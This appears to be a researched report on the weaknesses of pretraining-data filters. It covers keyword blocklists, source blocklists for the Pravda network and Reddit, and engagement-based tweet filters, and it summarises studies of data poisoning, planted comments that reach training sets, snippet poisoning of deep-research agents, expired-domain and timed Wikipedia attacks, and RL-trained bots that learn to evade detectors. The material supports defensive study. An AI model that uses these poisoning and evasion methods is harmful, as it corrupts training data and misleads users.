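The top row best matches the situation of someone who writes for a training set, because it involves no feedback. Lowd and Meek got those results by choosing words that are common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam. The figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because each is the best of four word lists, and a spammer without feedback would not know which list to use. With the Reuters news list, the attack took only 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against the other filter. A list from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, worked reasonably well against both, taking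 257 words against naive Bayes and 149 against the other filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them.

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it gave some words very large weights, which made it much easier to fool once the spammer could send test messages. Anyone who compared the two filters only on ordinary mail would have picked the more vulnerable one.

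The attacks with test messages cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on 5,000 more messages, with good words added to the spam, and the filters again blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack. However, the spammer in the experiment could not look for new words after the retraining, and Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

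Padding seems to work much less well against recent systems. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tests software that screens requests to a chatbot. Burying a harmful request in 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of innocent text got it past six such systems at most 5% of the time. In principle, padding could still defeat rules that depend on the share of listed words in a document, such as Olmo 3's rule for PDFs.

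### Making the list longer

The simplest response to a new code word is to add it to the list. But the audit of C4 shows that a list can remove a lot of harmless text even before anyone adds ambiguous words.

Dodge and colleagues used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 documents that C4's word list had removed into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. Most of what the list removed was therefore not the pornography that it might seem designed to catch, although the remaining 69% were not all harmless, since a group about politics can include abuse.

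Documents that mentioned sexual orientations, with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", were more likely to be removed than those that mentioned other identities. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents that contained these words. They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several concerned same-sex marriage or dating. By their judgment, the list was wrong about a large minority of these documents.

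The results for dialect are more lopsided. Dodge and colleagues labelled each document's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race.

| Most likely dialect of the document | Share removed by C4's word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

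After filtering, 97.8% of C4's documents had the White-aligned label and only 0.07% had the African American one. The labels describe a way of writing, not the author's identity, and they are rough because the model that assigned them to web pages learned from tweets. Even so, it is hard to attribute a sixfold difference to labelling errors alone. The difference arises partly because how offensive a rude word is depends on the speaker and the setting. Some groups use words in a friendly way among themselves that would be slurs from anyone else, and a string match treats both uses alike.

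Ambiguous code words make the trade-off much worse. Suppose that 100,000 posts contain the word "skype", and that one in 200 uses it as the hostile code from Operation Google. (That proportion is invented. Magu and colleagues labelled tweets until they had roughly equal numbers of hostile and harmless ones, so their sample doesn't show the real one.) Adding "skype" to the blocklist removes 500 hostile posts and 99,500 innocent ones, mostly from people talking about video calls, which is 199 innocent posts for every hostile one. If a share b of the posts with the word is hostile, the rule removes (1 − b)/b innocent posts for each hostile one, so by this count it does more harm than good whenever b is below one half.

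Checking the surrounding words helps, but not enough in this example. Magu and colleagues trained a classifier on the words that appeared together in each tweet. It classified 79% of the tweets correctly, catching 873 of 1,048 hostile tweets but also flagging 236 of 951 harmless ones. At the same rates, it would remove about 417 of the 500 hostile posts and 24,700 innocent ones, or 59 innocent posts for each hostile one. To remove fewer innocent posts than hostile ones, it would have to flag under 0.42% of the innocent posts instead of 25%. The classifier dates from 2017 and ignored word order, so a current model should come much closer, but any classifier needs a very low error rate on innocent posts when the hostile meaning is rare.

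Blocking a code word can also keep removing harmless posts after it has stopped catching new coded ones. People who used "skype" as a code can switch to another product name as soon as they notice the block, while everyone else goes on using the word in its normal sense. Adding the word late still catches the old code in archived posts.

### Reading for meaning

Developers can undo most simple respelling by normalising a copy of the text before matching it against the list. Normalisation maps look-alike characters to a single letter, turns "@" into "a", and removes dots or spaces inserted inside a word. This works because people who respell a word for a wide audience have to follow conventions that the audience knows. It adds some false positives, since Cyrillic letters are normal in Russian and "3" is usually a number, and it doesn't catch agreed code words, insinuation or ordinary words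 with a second meaning.

To catch disguised content, a developer needs a classifier that considers the whole passage. Older classifiers were easy to evade. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) found in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* that harmful content containing dog whistles avoided toxicity detection. Language models do better, but their performance depends heavily on the kind of disguise.

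Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, compared seven ways of disguising words. They wrote 20 short false claims about COVID-19 and replaced between one and five of the most telling words in each, producing 700 items. Seven language models judged whether each item contained misinformation, as a platform's moderation software might. The researchers then estimated how many words had to be replaced for a model to miss half of the items. The type of disguise affected this number more than the choice of model did. With respelled words, six of the seven models never reached that point, even with five words changed. With code words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast reached it at about 1.7 words and GPT-4o at 2.0.

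The code words that best hid the claims also made them hard to understand. When Fillies and colleagues replaced a single word with an unfamiliar code word, GPT-4o mini recovered the original only 40% of the time. They argue that a malicious author does best by disguising a claim as much as possible before most readers lose the meaning. This supports the idea that coded language loses readers, but the evidence is weak. The study used models instead of human readers, and the sentences lacked the shared history that lets a real community understand its own slang. It is also debatable whether a model is wrong to miss a false claim in a sentence whose key words are gone.

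Respelling can still be effective in Chinese. Wang and colleagues took 980 Chinese texts, most of them from collections of toxic posts, and either split characters into their parts or swapped in look-alikes from other scripts. People had little trouble with the changes and identified 99% of the altered characters correctly, even without context. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had more difficulty:

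- Of the texts that a model had labelled correctly in their original form, it got 24.3% wrong after the change.
- The share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, or 12.5 points when the changes covered the whole text.
- The share of harmless or unclear texts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points.
- Warning the models about disguised characters helped by only one or two points.

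Overall accuracy fell by only 5 points, much less than one might expect from the 24.3%, because many wrong answers also became right. Much of the effect is therefore instability rather than a steady drift towards letting harmful text through. The human labels were also shaky, since two annotators often disagreed before settling on a final version. But the disguise raised both kinds of error, so a developer could not fix the problem just by making the classifier stricter. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating odd-looking text as harmful in itself, since dialect writing and playful typography look odd too.

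Context makes the biggest difference for in-group slang. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to define terms from two extremist forums, and experts checked the answers. For a misogynist forum, the model got 44.7% right when it saw only the term and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% right with fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term. For a white supremacist forum, whose users rely more on acronyms and symbols, ten posts brought it to 73.5%. Ambiguous words remained difficult even with ten posts. For example, the forum's users had given "apache" a hostile second meaning, but all ten posts in the prompt happened to be about helicopters.

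A training filter rarely has that much context. Dolma's rules, for example, check a Reddit post without its thread or other posts that use the same slang. A developer could collect examples of how suspicious terms are used, but would first have to know which terms are suspicious. Reading every page with a large model would also take far more computation than matching words. De Kock and colleagues note that developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data, which could make the resulting models worse at recognising such language. They suggest using separate models to write text and to monitor it.

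All of these tests concern coded or disguised language, and a good decoder doesn't help against manipulation written in plain language. Invented praise for a food supplement can be polite, correctly spelled and literal, and some poisoned text contains no false claims. To stop such text, developers need information beyond the wording, such as where the text came from and who wrote it.

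## Why does dropping subreddits or websites not drop the manipulators?

A source filter ignores wording, so it removes even polite, literal propaganda if it comes from a listed website. This works as long as unwanted text stays in the listed sources, and noise mostly does. A pornography site keeps publishing pornography, and a subreddit full of adult posts this year will probably be full of them next year. The people who write there have no reason to move when a developer makes a blocklist.

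Manipulators have a reason to use category routing, which means choosing a text's place, label or form so that it falls into a category the filter keeps. If the filter works by subreddit or website, they can post in a forum that developers want to keep, open websites that aren't on any list yet, or get a trusted outlet to publish the text.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish nothing original, only posts copied in bulk from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official Russian sites. The research company CheckFirst has collected 15 million of the network's articles since June 2023, from 88 websites in 47 languages (Nelly P., 2026, *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*). The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The European Union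 sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025. In October 2026 the sites were still publishing about 18,000 articles a day.

A developer who lists those 88 sites removes 15 million articles as easily as 15, and CheckFirst publishes free data on each site, but keeping the list complete is harder. *TildeOpen LLM* cites VIGINUM's finding of over 190 websites, while *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help to spread state propaganda, counts about 150 domains and over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. (CheckFirst's cleaned data contain only about 3 million articles from the whole period before 2025.) The site counts probably differ because sites come and go and because some researchers count every subdomain separately. A developer who copies an old list may miss some of the sites.

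New sites are also hard to spot. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.2 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains in a single crawl. About 768 million of the page addresses were new to the archive, though many were on old sites. Nobody can review that many domains by hand, so a list of propaganda sites contains only those that somebody has investigated or that software has flagged.

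### DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl

Much of the earlier reporting on the network concerned chatbots that found Pravda pages through web search. Some researchers attribute those citations to a shortage of credible pages on niche topics, not to manipulation. In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* examined training data instead. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.)

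In its audit, DFRLab first searched Common Crawl for pages from several influence operations. It then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model would continue with the rest. Llama 3.1 405B Base is a large open model from Meta without fine-tuning, so it continues whatever text it receives. If it reproduces a long and specific passage almost word for word, it has very probably seen that passage in training.

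| Material | What Common Crawl held | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English-language site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not tested at scale, because most of the text is newer than the model's training data |
| A January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster | At least 17 copies from 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
| A press release by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster | Archived (no count given) | The press release, almost word for word |
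| A site run by Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Nothing |
| News sites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms | Pages with no article text | Nothing |

The RT article promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Its reproduction is good evidence that state propaganda has entered a major model's training data. It is weaker evidence that the propaganda evaded a filter, since RT publishes under its own name and anyone could have blocked its domain. Meta either did not exclude RT or missed copies of the article elsewhere.

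The article's many copies probably helped the model memorise it. The number of copies that survive depends on how a developer removes duplicates. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media pages from FineWeb, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates only within each crawl, so an article that stayed online could enter the dataset again with every new crawl. Removing duplicates across all crawls would have left 58 million of those pages.

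DFRLab took the Doppelgänger result as a sign that a page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a model. Meta's filters may have removed the site. Or the model may have trained on the pages without seeing any one of them often enough to recite it, so its failure to recite them is only weak evidence that they weren't in the data. The Glassbridge articles were missing from Common Crawl because the sites load them with a script that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages.

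DFRLab acknowledges that the archive is only a rough guide to what the model saw, because Meta deduplicates, filters and scores its data before training. It also notes that the model's data end in December 2023, which put it about two generations behind the leading models when the audit appeared, and that nobody can reconstruct a training set exactly by prompting a model. These caveats are hard to reconcile with DFRLab's statement that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on Russian foreign policy. The audit shows that the archive contains 40,000 of these pages, a very small share of the billions it holds. They could still matter on obscure topics, or in languages with little other text.

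DFRLab recommends filtering data before training because it sees retraining as the only remedy once text is in a model's weights. It advises developers to audit archives such as Common Crawl and remove harmful material. It is most concerned about smaller developers and makers of open models, who rely more on public data and tend to have weaker quality controls.

### Borrowing a trusted website

The CGTN press release reached the model by a different route from the RT article. It advertised a documentary about the Iraq War and came out around an American summit on democracy in March 2023. CGTN sent it through a commercial press release service, which supplies announcements to many other websites. A filter that blocks only CGTN's own domain lets those copies through. CGTN was probably trying to reach journalists and readers, since paying for press releases is ordinary publicity, but someone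 who wants to reach a model could use the same route.

In March 2025 CheckFirst found over 1,900 links to Pravda sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, and 153 Community Notes on X (corrections that users attach to posts) that referred to those sites. A Wikipedia editor who relies on a Pravda article may repeat its claims in Wikipedia's own text. A filter that blocks every Pravda domain still keeps that text because it is on Wikipedia, which no developer wants to drop.

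Manipulators can also add text to other people's websites through comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the software and filters that the Olmo 3 team had used.

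The software that extracts a page's main text kept 72% of the planted comments. The filters, which included blocklists of web addresses, then kept 5.5% of those pages. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data. The filters kept pages with their original comments at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the planted text made little difference to whether a page survived.

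The 0.13% is an upper limit for this method, because it assumes that the manipulator can post on every page with a comment section and that no moderator removes anything. Graf and colleagues also tried planting advertisements, which failed because the crawler's copy of a page leaves out the text of advertisements. Even so, to remove one planted comment from a local newspaper's website, a source filter has to remove the whole newspaper.

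### Reddit in 2026

Reddit is an obvious target because chatbots cite it often. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes stealth marketing by brands that want ChatGPT or Gemini to mention them. OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have deals to use Reddit content.

In May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said that companies selling these products were secretly posting there to influence chatbots' answers (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). The ban also stops honest users from posting about these topics.

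One of the moderators later described a suspected case in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Somebody asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After the thread attracted comments, the poster edited the post to add a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking. The moderator believed that the app's makers had staged the thread and used bots for some of the comments. A source filter would have kept the thread because it was in an established forum, and its ordinary wording would have passed a keyword blocklist.

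The 404 Media article was mainly about an experiment at Cornell Tech. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open research programs, which answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations. They gave the programs 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants. For each topic, they found the page of user-written content, often a Reddit thread, that the searches returned most frequently. They then edited that page's search snippet, adding about 13 words that recommended an invented product or business. They made the edit inside their own software, so nothing appeared on the live web.

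The programs recommended the invented item in 22% to 37% of all their reports, and in 38% to 51% of the reports where the search had returned the altered page. In another test, the programs received whole Reddit threads with a longer planted passage at the end. The passage made up 0.5% to 4% of everything they retrieved, but they still recommended the item in 30% to 53% of the cases where they had received the passage.

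These results may not carry over to the best commercial products. All three programs used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research tools without posting false text in public, but they could count those tools' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's reports and 0.4% in OpenAI's, so exposure to this kind of text varies greatly between products.

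Opponents of AI have also organised on Reddit. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a subreddit about poisoning AI, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. The article calls it r/poison, but the Reddit spokesperson it quotes calls it r/poisonai, and Reddit is more likely to have the name right. Invented posts saying Donald Trump had died of rabies led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat the story for a time. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that the wider movement wants to spoil the training data of future models. The DuckDuckGo case doesn't show that the movement can do this, because the summary drew on recent web pages.

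The marketing posts, the Cornell experiment and the rabies story all concern text that a chatbot looks up when it answers, so none of these Reddit cases shows that planted text has changed a model through training. But they do show that people are already planting text in forums that a source filter would keep. If a developer later trains on those forums, the planted posts will be in the data unless a moderator or another rule has removed them.

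A blocklist compiled like Dolma's, from banned subreddits and those with many adult posts, would probably miss even an openly anti-AI subreddit, which a developer could easily add by name. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the content was clearly satire. A model developer needs to know whether a subreddit's posts are unsuitable for training, which Reddit's ban policy isn't designed to determine.

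### Buying votes

Dolma's rules also dropped comments with fewer than three votes. This threshold doesn't ensure that readers approved of text planted in a good forum, because manipulators can buy votes. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), an article on a small news site, lists prices from 2 November 2026: two cents for an upvote, 56 cents for an account registered in 2022, and 20 cents for a comment posted from an established account. At the advertised price, three upvotes for each of a thousand comments would cost $60.

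An advertisement for votes doesn't prove that they arrive or last. Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). The spokesperson who spoke to AdNews said that recent improvements were blocking 23 million spam views a day, had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, and had cut users' exposure to spam by 20%.

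Those numbers are large, but we can't calculate Reddit's recall from them because nobody knows how many fake votes and posts it misses. After a 20% cut in exposure, users still see 80% as much spam as before. An archive also stores each comment's score as it stood when the archive copied it, so training data taken from the archive can still count fake votes that Reddit cancelled later.

Since March 2026, Reddit has asked accounts to prove that a person is behind them, but only if it already suspects them of being automated. Novaknown argues that this would not have stopped an earlier experiment in which University of Zurich researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a debating forum, over about four months. The accounts posed as people with invented life stories, and other users reportedly did not notice. The accounts won 137 awards that users give when a comment changes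 their mind. Each account had a researcher behind it, so it could have passed the check.

The Zurich accounts won their awards by being persuasive. Even if Reddit cancelled every bought vote, a manipulator could still win real votes with a convincing story, because users can't check whether a stranger's story is true.

### Expired domains and timed edits

Researchers knew before the Pravda network became prominent that a trusted address could deliver untrustworthy content. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied image datasets that consist of captions and web addresses, so anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the listed sites. Some of those sites' domain names had expired, and anyone who bought them could put any picture at the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in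 either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets. Earlier experiments had shown that such small shares could be enough to poison a model that learns from pictures and captions.

The researchers bought several domains to see whether people still downloaded the datasets. They answered every request with an error message and counted over 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

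Carlini and colleagues' second attack targeted Wikipedia. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which include any vandalism not yet reverted. The snapshot schedule was predictable, so an attacker could make a malicious edit just before an article was captured. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that this would have worked for 6.5% of English articles, and for up to 25% in some smaller languages. They edited nothing themselves, and they note that Wikipedia's bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker below those rates.

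After the team alerted the maintainers, six of the datasets began to include a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. The most popular download program can now check these hashes, but three datasets published after the first version of the paper did not include them. A strict check would also probably discard many harmless pictures. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original pictures were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing.

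The team also told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested adding articles to snapshots in random order or delaying each snapshot until editors had corrected it. They estimated that editors revert half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would remove most of them.

Developers of text models mostly use pages that Common Crawl has already stored, so buying an expired domain doesn't change those copies. But the next crawl will save the new owner's pages under the old domain name, and a source filter will treat them the same way it treated the previous owner's. Carlini and colleagues concluded that for general web crawls "any notion of which domains to trust is ad-hoc at best."

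### What a source list costs the manipulator

A blocklist can still make manipulation slower and more expensive, even if it can't stop it, partly because crawlers collect few pages from new sites. Pravda's English-language site had been growing since 2023, but Common Crawl held only 37 of its pages in November 2024. DFRLab thinks the crawler then began to rank the site as more important. If a developer blocks the domain, its owners have to start again with a new one and wait for crawlers to collect more than a few of its pages.

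Suppose a crawler notices a new site d months after it launches and then saves q pages a month, and researchers add the site to a blocklist L months after it launches. A developer can apply the newest blocklist to the entire archive, so a site contributes pages only if it is less than L months old when the developer builds the dataset. Such a site contributes at most q(L − d) pages, or none if L is less than d.

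The English Pravda site added about 3,300 pages a month between November 2024 and November 2025. If the crawler starts collecting pages from a similar site after 12 months, up to 20,000 pages would get through if researchers took 18 months to list the site, and none if they took six. VIGINUM exposed the network nine months before the English site's pages began to accumulate in Common Crawl, so a developer who followed the public reporting could probably have kept nearly all of them out. This calculation doesn't apply to someone who buys an expired domain that the crawler already visits often, or who posts on a trusted site.

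Zhang and colleagues tested a blocklist against their own attack, though on text that a program looks up rather than on training data. Blocking eight large sites with user-written content, including Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, in one of the three research programs completely stopped the attack through those sites. Reports drew on an average of 10.2 web pages instead of 12.5, and their quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues warn that the score may not capture the loss of first-hand experience, and that the list does nothing about smaller forums or hacked websites.

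A list also pushes manipulators towards places where other people can stop them. The owner of a propaganda site can leave an article up for years, but a moderator may delete a Reddit post within the hour. Comment sections are also less efficient than a website of one's own. By Graf and colleagues' figures, only about one planted comment in 25 would reach the training data, even if no moderator intervened. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Getting that many through would take roughly 6,300 comments, which is a nuisance for someone working by hand but not for an operator with automated accounts.

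Strict blocklists also shrink the training data, by an amount that varies greatly by language. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied only 0.19% of English pages in FineWeb in 2025, so dropping all of it would hardly reduce the amount of text. In Uyghur it supplied 17.8% of the pages, and a little over half of those came from outlets under government control. Blocking the controlled outlets would remove about a tenth of the Uyghur pages, but if a developer keeps them, the model learns its Uyghur partly from government-controlled media.

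The TildeOpen team concluded that filtering out a list of propaganda sites was not enough to clean Russian text. Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's on certain subjects, so ordinary Russian websites are also likely to be one-sided on those subjects. The team therefore filtered Russian text by topic as well as by domain.

Source filters can even increase manipulators' share of the data when reputable sites opt out. In FineWeb's English pages, the government-controlled share of state media rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to 93% in mid-2025. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to independent broadcasters starting to block crawlers, while the number of pages from controlled outlets changed much less. They applied 2025 labels to every year, but the 2022 labels show a similar long-term rise. Developers have good reasons to respect opt-outs, as the makers of Apertus did.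 But the Pravda sites give crawlers a full directory of their pages, so a filter based only on owners' wishes leaves their propaganda in the data while removing independent broadcasters that opt out.

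## Why does removing categories of tweets leave manipulated tweets in?

All posts on X, formerly Twitter, are on one website, so a developer can't filter them by blocking bad sites. A category filter has to go by what a post looks like and how people reacted to it. The best evidence that such a filter might be worth having is in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, where Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on junk tweets and measured how much worse the models became.

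### The "brain rot" experiment

Xing and colleagues started from a million posts and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens (about 20 words) and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. Control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no likes, reposts, replies or quotes.

The quality definition is based on a tweet's content, not its popularity. GPT-4o mini labelled tweets junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about an enviable lifestyle, and high-quality if they were accurate, thoughtful or educational. Three researchers labelled a sample using the same instructions, and the model agreed with them 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for random labelling.

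The team then took four finished models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and three smaller Qwen models, and continued their pretraining on 1.22 million tokens of tweets. Afterwards they fine-tuned each model briefly so it would follow instructions again.

Llama's performance declined the most. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 72.1% with step-by-step reasoning after training on the control tweets, but 57.2% after training on short, popular ones. On RULER-CWE, which tests finding the most common words in a long text, the scores were 83.7% and 52.3%. Llama gave most of its wrong answers to the science questions without reasoning first. Fine-tuning on ten times as many examples still left it 17 points below the original model.

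The other three models lost only 4 to 7 points on the science questions. Defining junk by quality also produced weaker effects. Llama scored 76.6% after training on high-quality tweets and 67.7% after training on junk, but the loss disappeared when a fifth of the training text was high-quality.

Sorting tweets by popularity alone produced a gap of 16.6 points on the science questions, compared with 10 points for length alone. Xing and colleagues argue that this is more than "garbage in, garbage out", because popularity isn't a measure of quality. They suggest screening training data by engagement.

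### How much would the filter remove?

Xing and colleagues later added comparisons with random tweets and with ordinary web pages from C4. The table shows Llama's scores, in per cent, after extra training on each kind of text. The long-text column averages 13 tasks.

| Text used for the extra training | Science questions, with reasoning | Long-text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long tweets with no likes or other reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 |
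| Web pages from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Random tweets hurt long-text performance more than half as much as short, popular ones did, though few of them were both short and popular. In the full collection, 51% of tweets had at most 30 tokens and 2.8% had a popularity above 500. Xing and colleagues found little correlation between length and popularity, so a filter that drops short, popular tweets would remove about 1.5% of the collection. Llama scored almost as well when such tweets made up a fifth of the training text as it did with none, so removing 1.5% would probably make little difference. To get the results in the second row, a developer would have to keep only long tweets that nobody had reacted to, roughly one in 180.

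The experiment is good evidence that further training on a high concentration of tweets can harm a finished model, but weaker evidence for this particular filter. It used one platform and little text, whereas ordinary pretraining would mix the tweets with trillions of other tokens. Llama lost ten points on the science questions even when trained on C4, so some of the damage came from the extra training itself. A 70-billion-parameter Llama also got worse after training on junk, losing five points on the science questions without step-by-step reasoning, but Xing and colleagues report no control group for it. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The researchers also didn't separate misinformation from other junk, so their results don't show what false claims do to a model.

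### One false claim, written twice

Nobody wrote those tweets to get past Xing and colleagues' definitions. But a manipulator who wants future chatbots to say, for example, that an invented supplement cures hay fever can choose a post's length, tone and hashtags, and whether to label it as advertising.

Manipulators could write the claim as engagement bait, in 25 tokens with capital letters, a hashtag and a hint that doctors are hiding the truth. Suppose this post gets 2,000 likes. They could also make the same claim in 120 tokens, as a calm account of one person's spring, and get no likes. The table shows the results of applying four category rules to both versions. These results follow from the rules' definitions, not from an experiment.

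| Category rule | Engagement bait | Plain long post |
|---|---|---|
| Drop posts that are short and popular | Dropped | Kept |
| Drop posts that a language model labels junk | Very probably dropped | Probably kept |
| Drop posts with hashtags, capitals or clickbait words | Dropped | Kept |
| Drop posts that their authors label as advertising | Kept unless labelled | Kept unless labelled |

The plain post also meets both conditions for Xing and colleagues' control group. It costs almost nothing to write, apart from any subscription that X requires for longer posts. Hardly anyone sees it, which would be a serious drawback for a propagandist who wants human readers, but a crawler or a data export can copy a post that nobody has liked.

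Only the quality label depends on what a tweet claims. GPT-4o mini is instructed to count unsupported assertions and misinformation as junk, so it might reject the plain post too. But a model can't check whether a newly invented product works, and a personal story contains little to check. In Xing and colleagues' data, the tweets labelled high-quality included a lot of long political commentary, much of it negative in tone. This doesn't mean any of it was manipulation, but political manipulation could easily take that form.

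A classifier that sorts posts by topic wouldn't help either. It would put both versions under health, along with honest posts about hay fever, so dropping the topic would remove the honest posts too.

Whether an author can evade the engagement rule and still cause harm depends on which harm the developer wants to prevent. If the developer is worried that short, viral fragments teach a model to skip its reasoning, a manipulator who switches to long, calm posts probably no longer causes that harm. But a manipulator spreading a false claim about a supplement can make the same claim in a long, calm post.

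### Buying popularity

Manipulators can buy popularity on X, as they can on Reddit. In autumn 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts tested how well seven platforms, including X, resist this. They published 126 non-political posts across them and spent €252 on fake likes, comments, shares, views and followers. They reported the results in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence.

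The researchers had bought the engagement themselves, so they knew which accounts were fake and could measure how many each platform caught. X removed 82% of the fake accounts within five weeks, far more than most of the other platforms, but 43% of the fake engagement on X was still there after four weeks. X was the most expensive platform for a standard basket of likes, comments, views and followers, although €10 bought 156,000 views. X removed only 2.5% of a sample of reported fake accounts.

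A developer who copies the posts before the clean-up records the inflated numbers. These can get a post past rules that require some popularity, such as Dolma's minimum of three votes. The engagement rule from the brain rot study instead drops popular posts if they are short, so someone could buy likes for an opponent's short posts to push them above 500 and out of the training set. A post with a few dozen likes would pass both kinds of rule.

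### Finding the accounts behind the posts

A developer could look for the accounts that run a campaign and drop everything they wrote, instead of judging each post. Researchers have worked on detecting such accounts for over a decade. Some detectors target bots, which are accounts run by software, while others target coordination, such as many accounts sharing the same links at almost the same time.

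Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues examined what else the accounts that had delivered their purchases were promoting. Across the platforms, commercial bots mostly promoted non-political material, such as cryptocurrency scams. On X, the accounts they examined also reposted attacks on the European Union's Digital Services Act and on the Biden administration, and posts that portrayed China's military as superior to America's.

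*TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector that correctly classified 98.5% of accounts in one dataset of bots driven by language models and 97.5% in another. But *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that random sampling often inflates scores on standard bot benchmarks. If the training and test accounts come from the same collection, a detector can score well by learning the habits of those particular bots. The paper recommends testing detectors on accounts from a later period or a different platform.

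Changes in bots have made detectors less reliable before. Cresci and colleagues showed in 2017 that existing classifiers did much worse on spambots designed to look human, as *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) recounts. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of coordinated campaigns on Telegram, detectors trained on older datasets also lost accuracy on a simulated network of bots run by language models.

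*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on bots that had learned to avoid detection. The data came from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots and 225 recruited people, 86 of whom took an active part. The software controlling the bots had learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It received rewards for winning followers and shifting opinions, and penalties when the network's bot detector suspended an account.

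Detectors trained on standard benchmarks did about as well as guessing, with accuracies between 39% and 56%. One labeled every account a bot and was right 51% of the time, which implies that about half of the accounts in the test were bots. The participants' reports, weighted by each participant's reliability, were 65% accurate.

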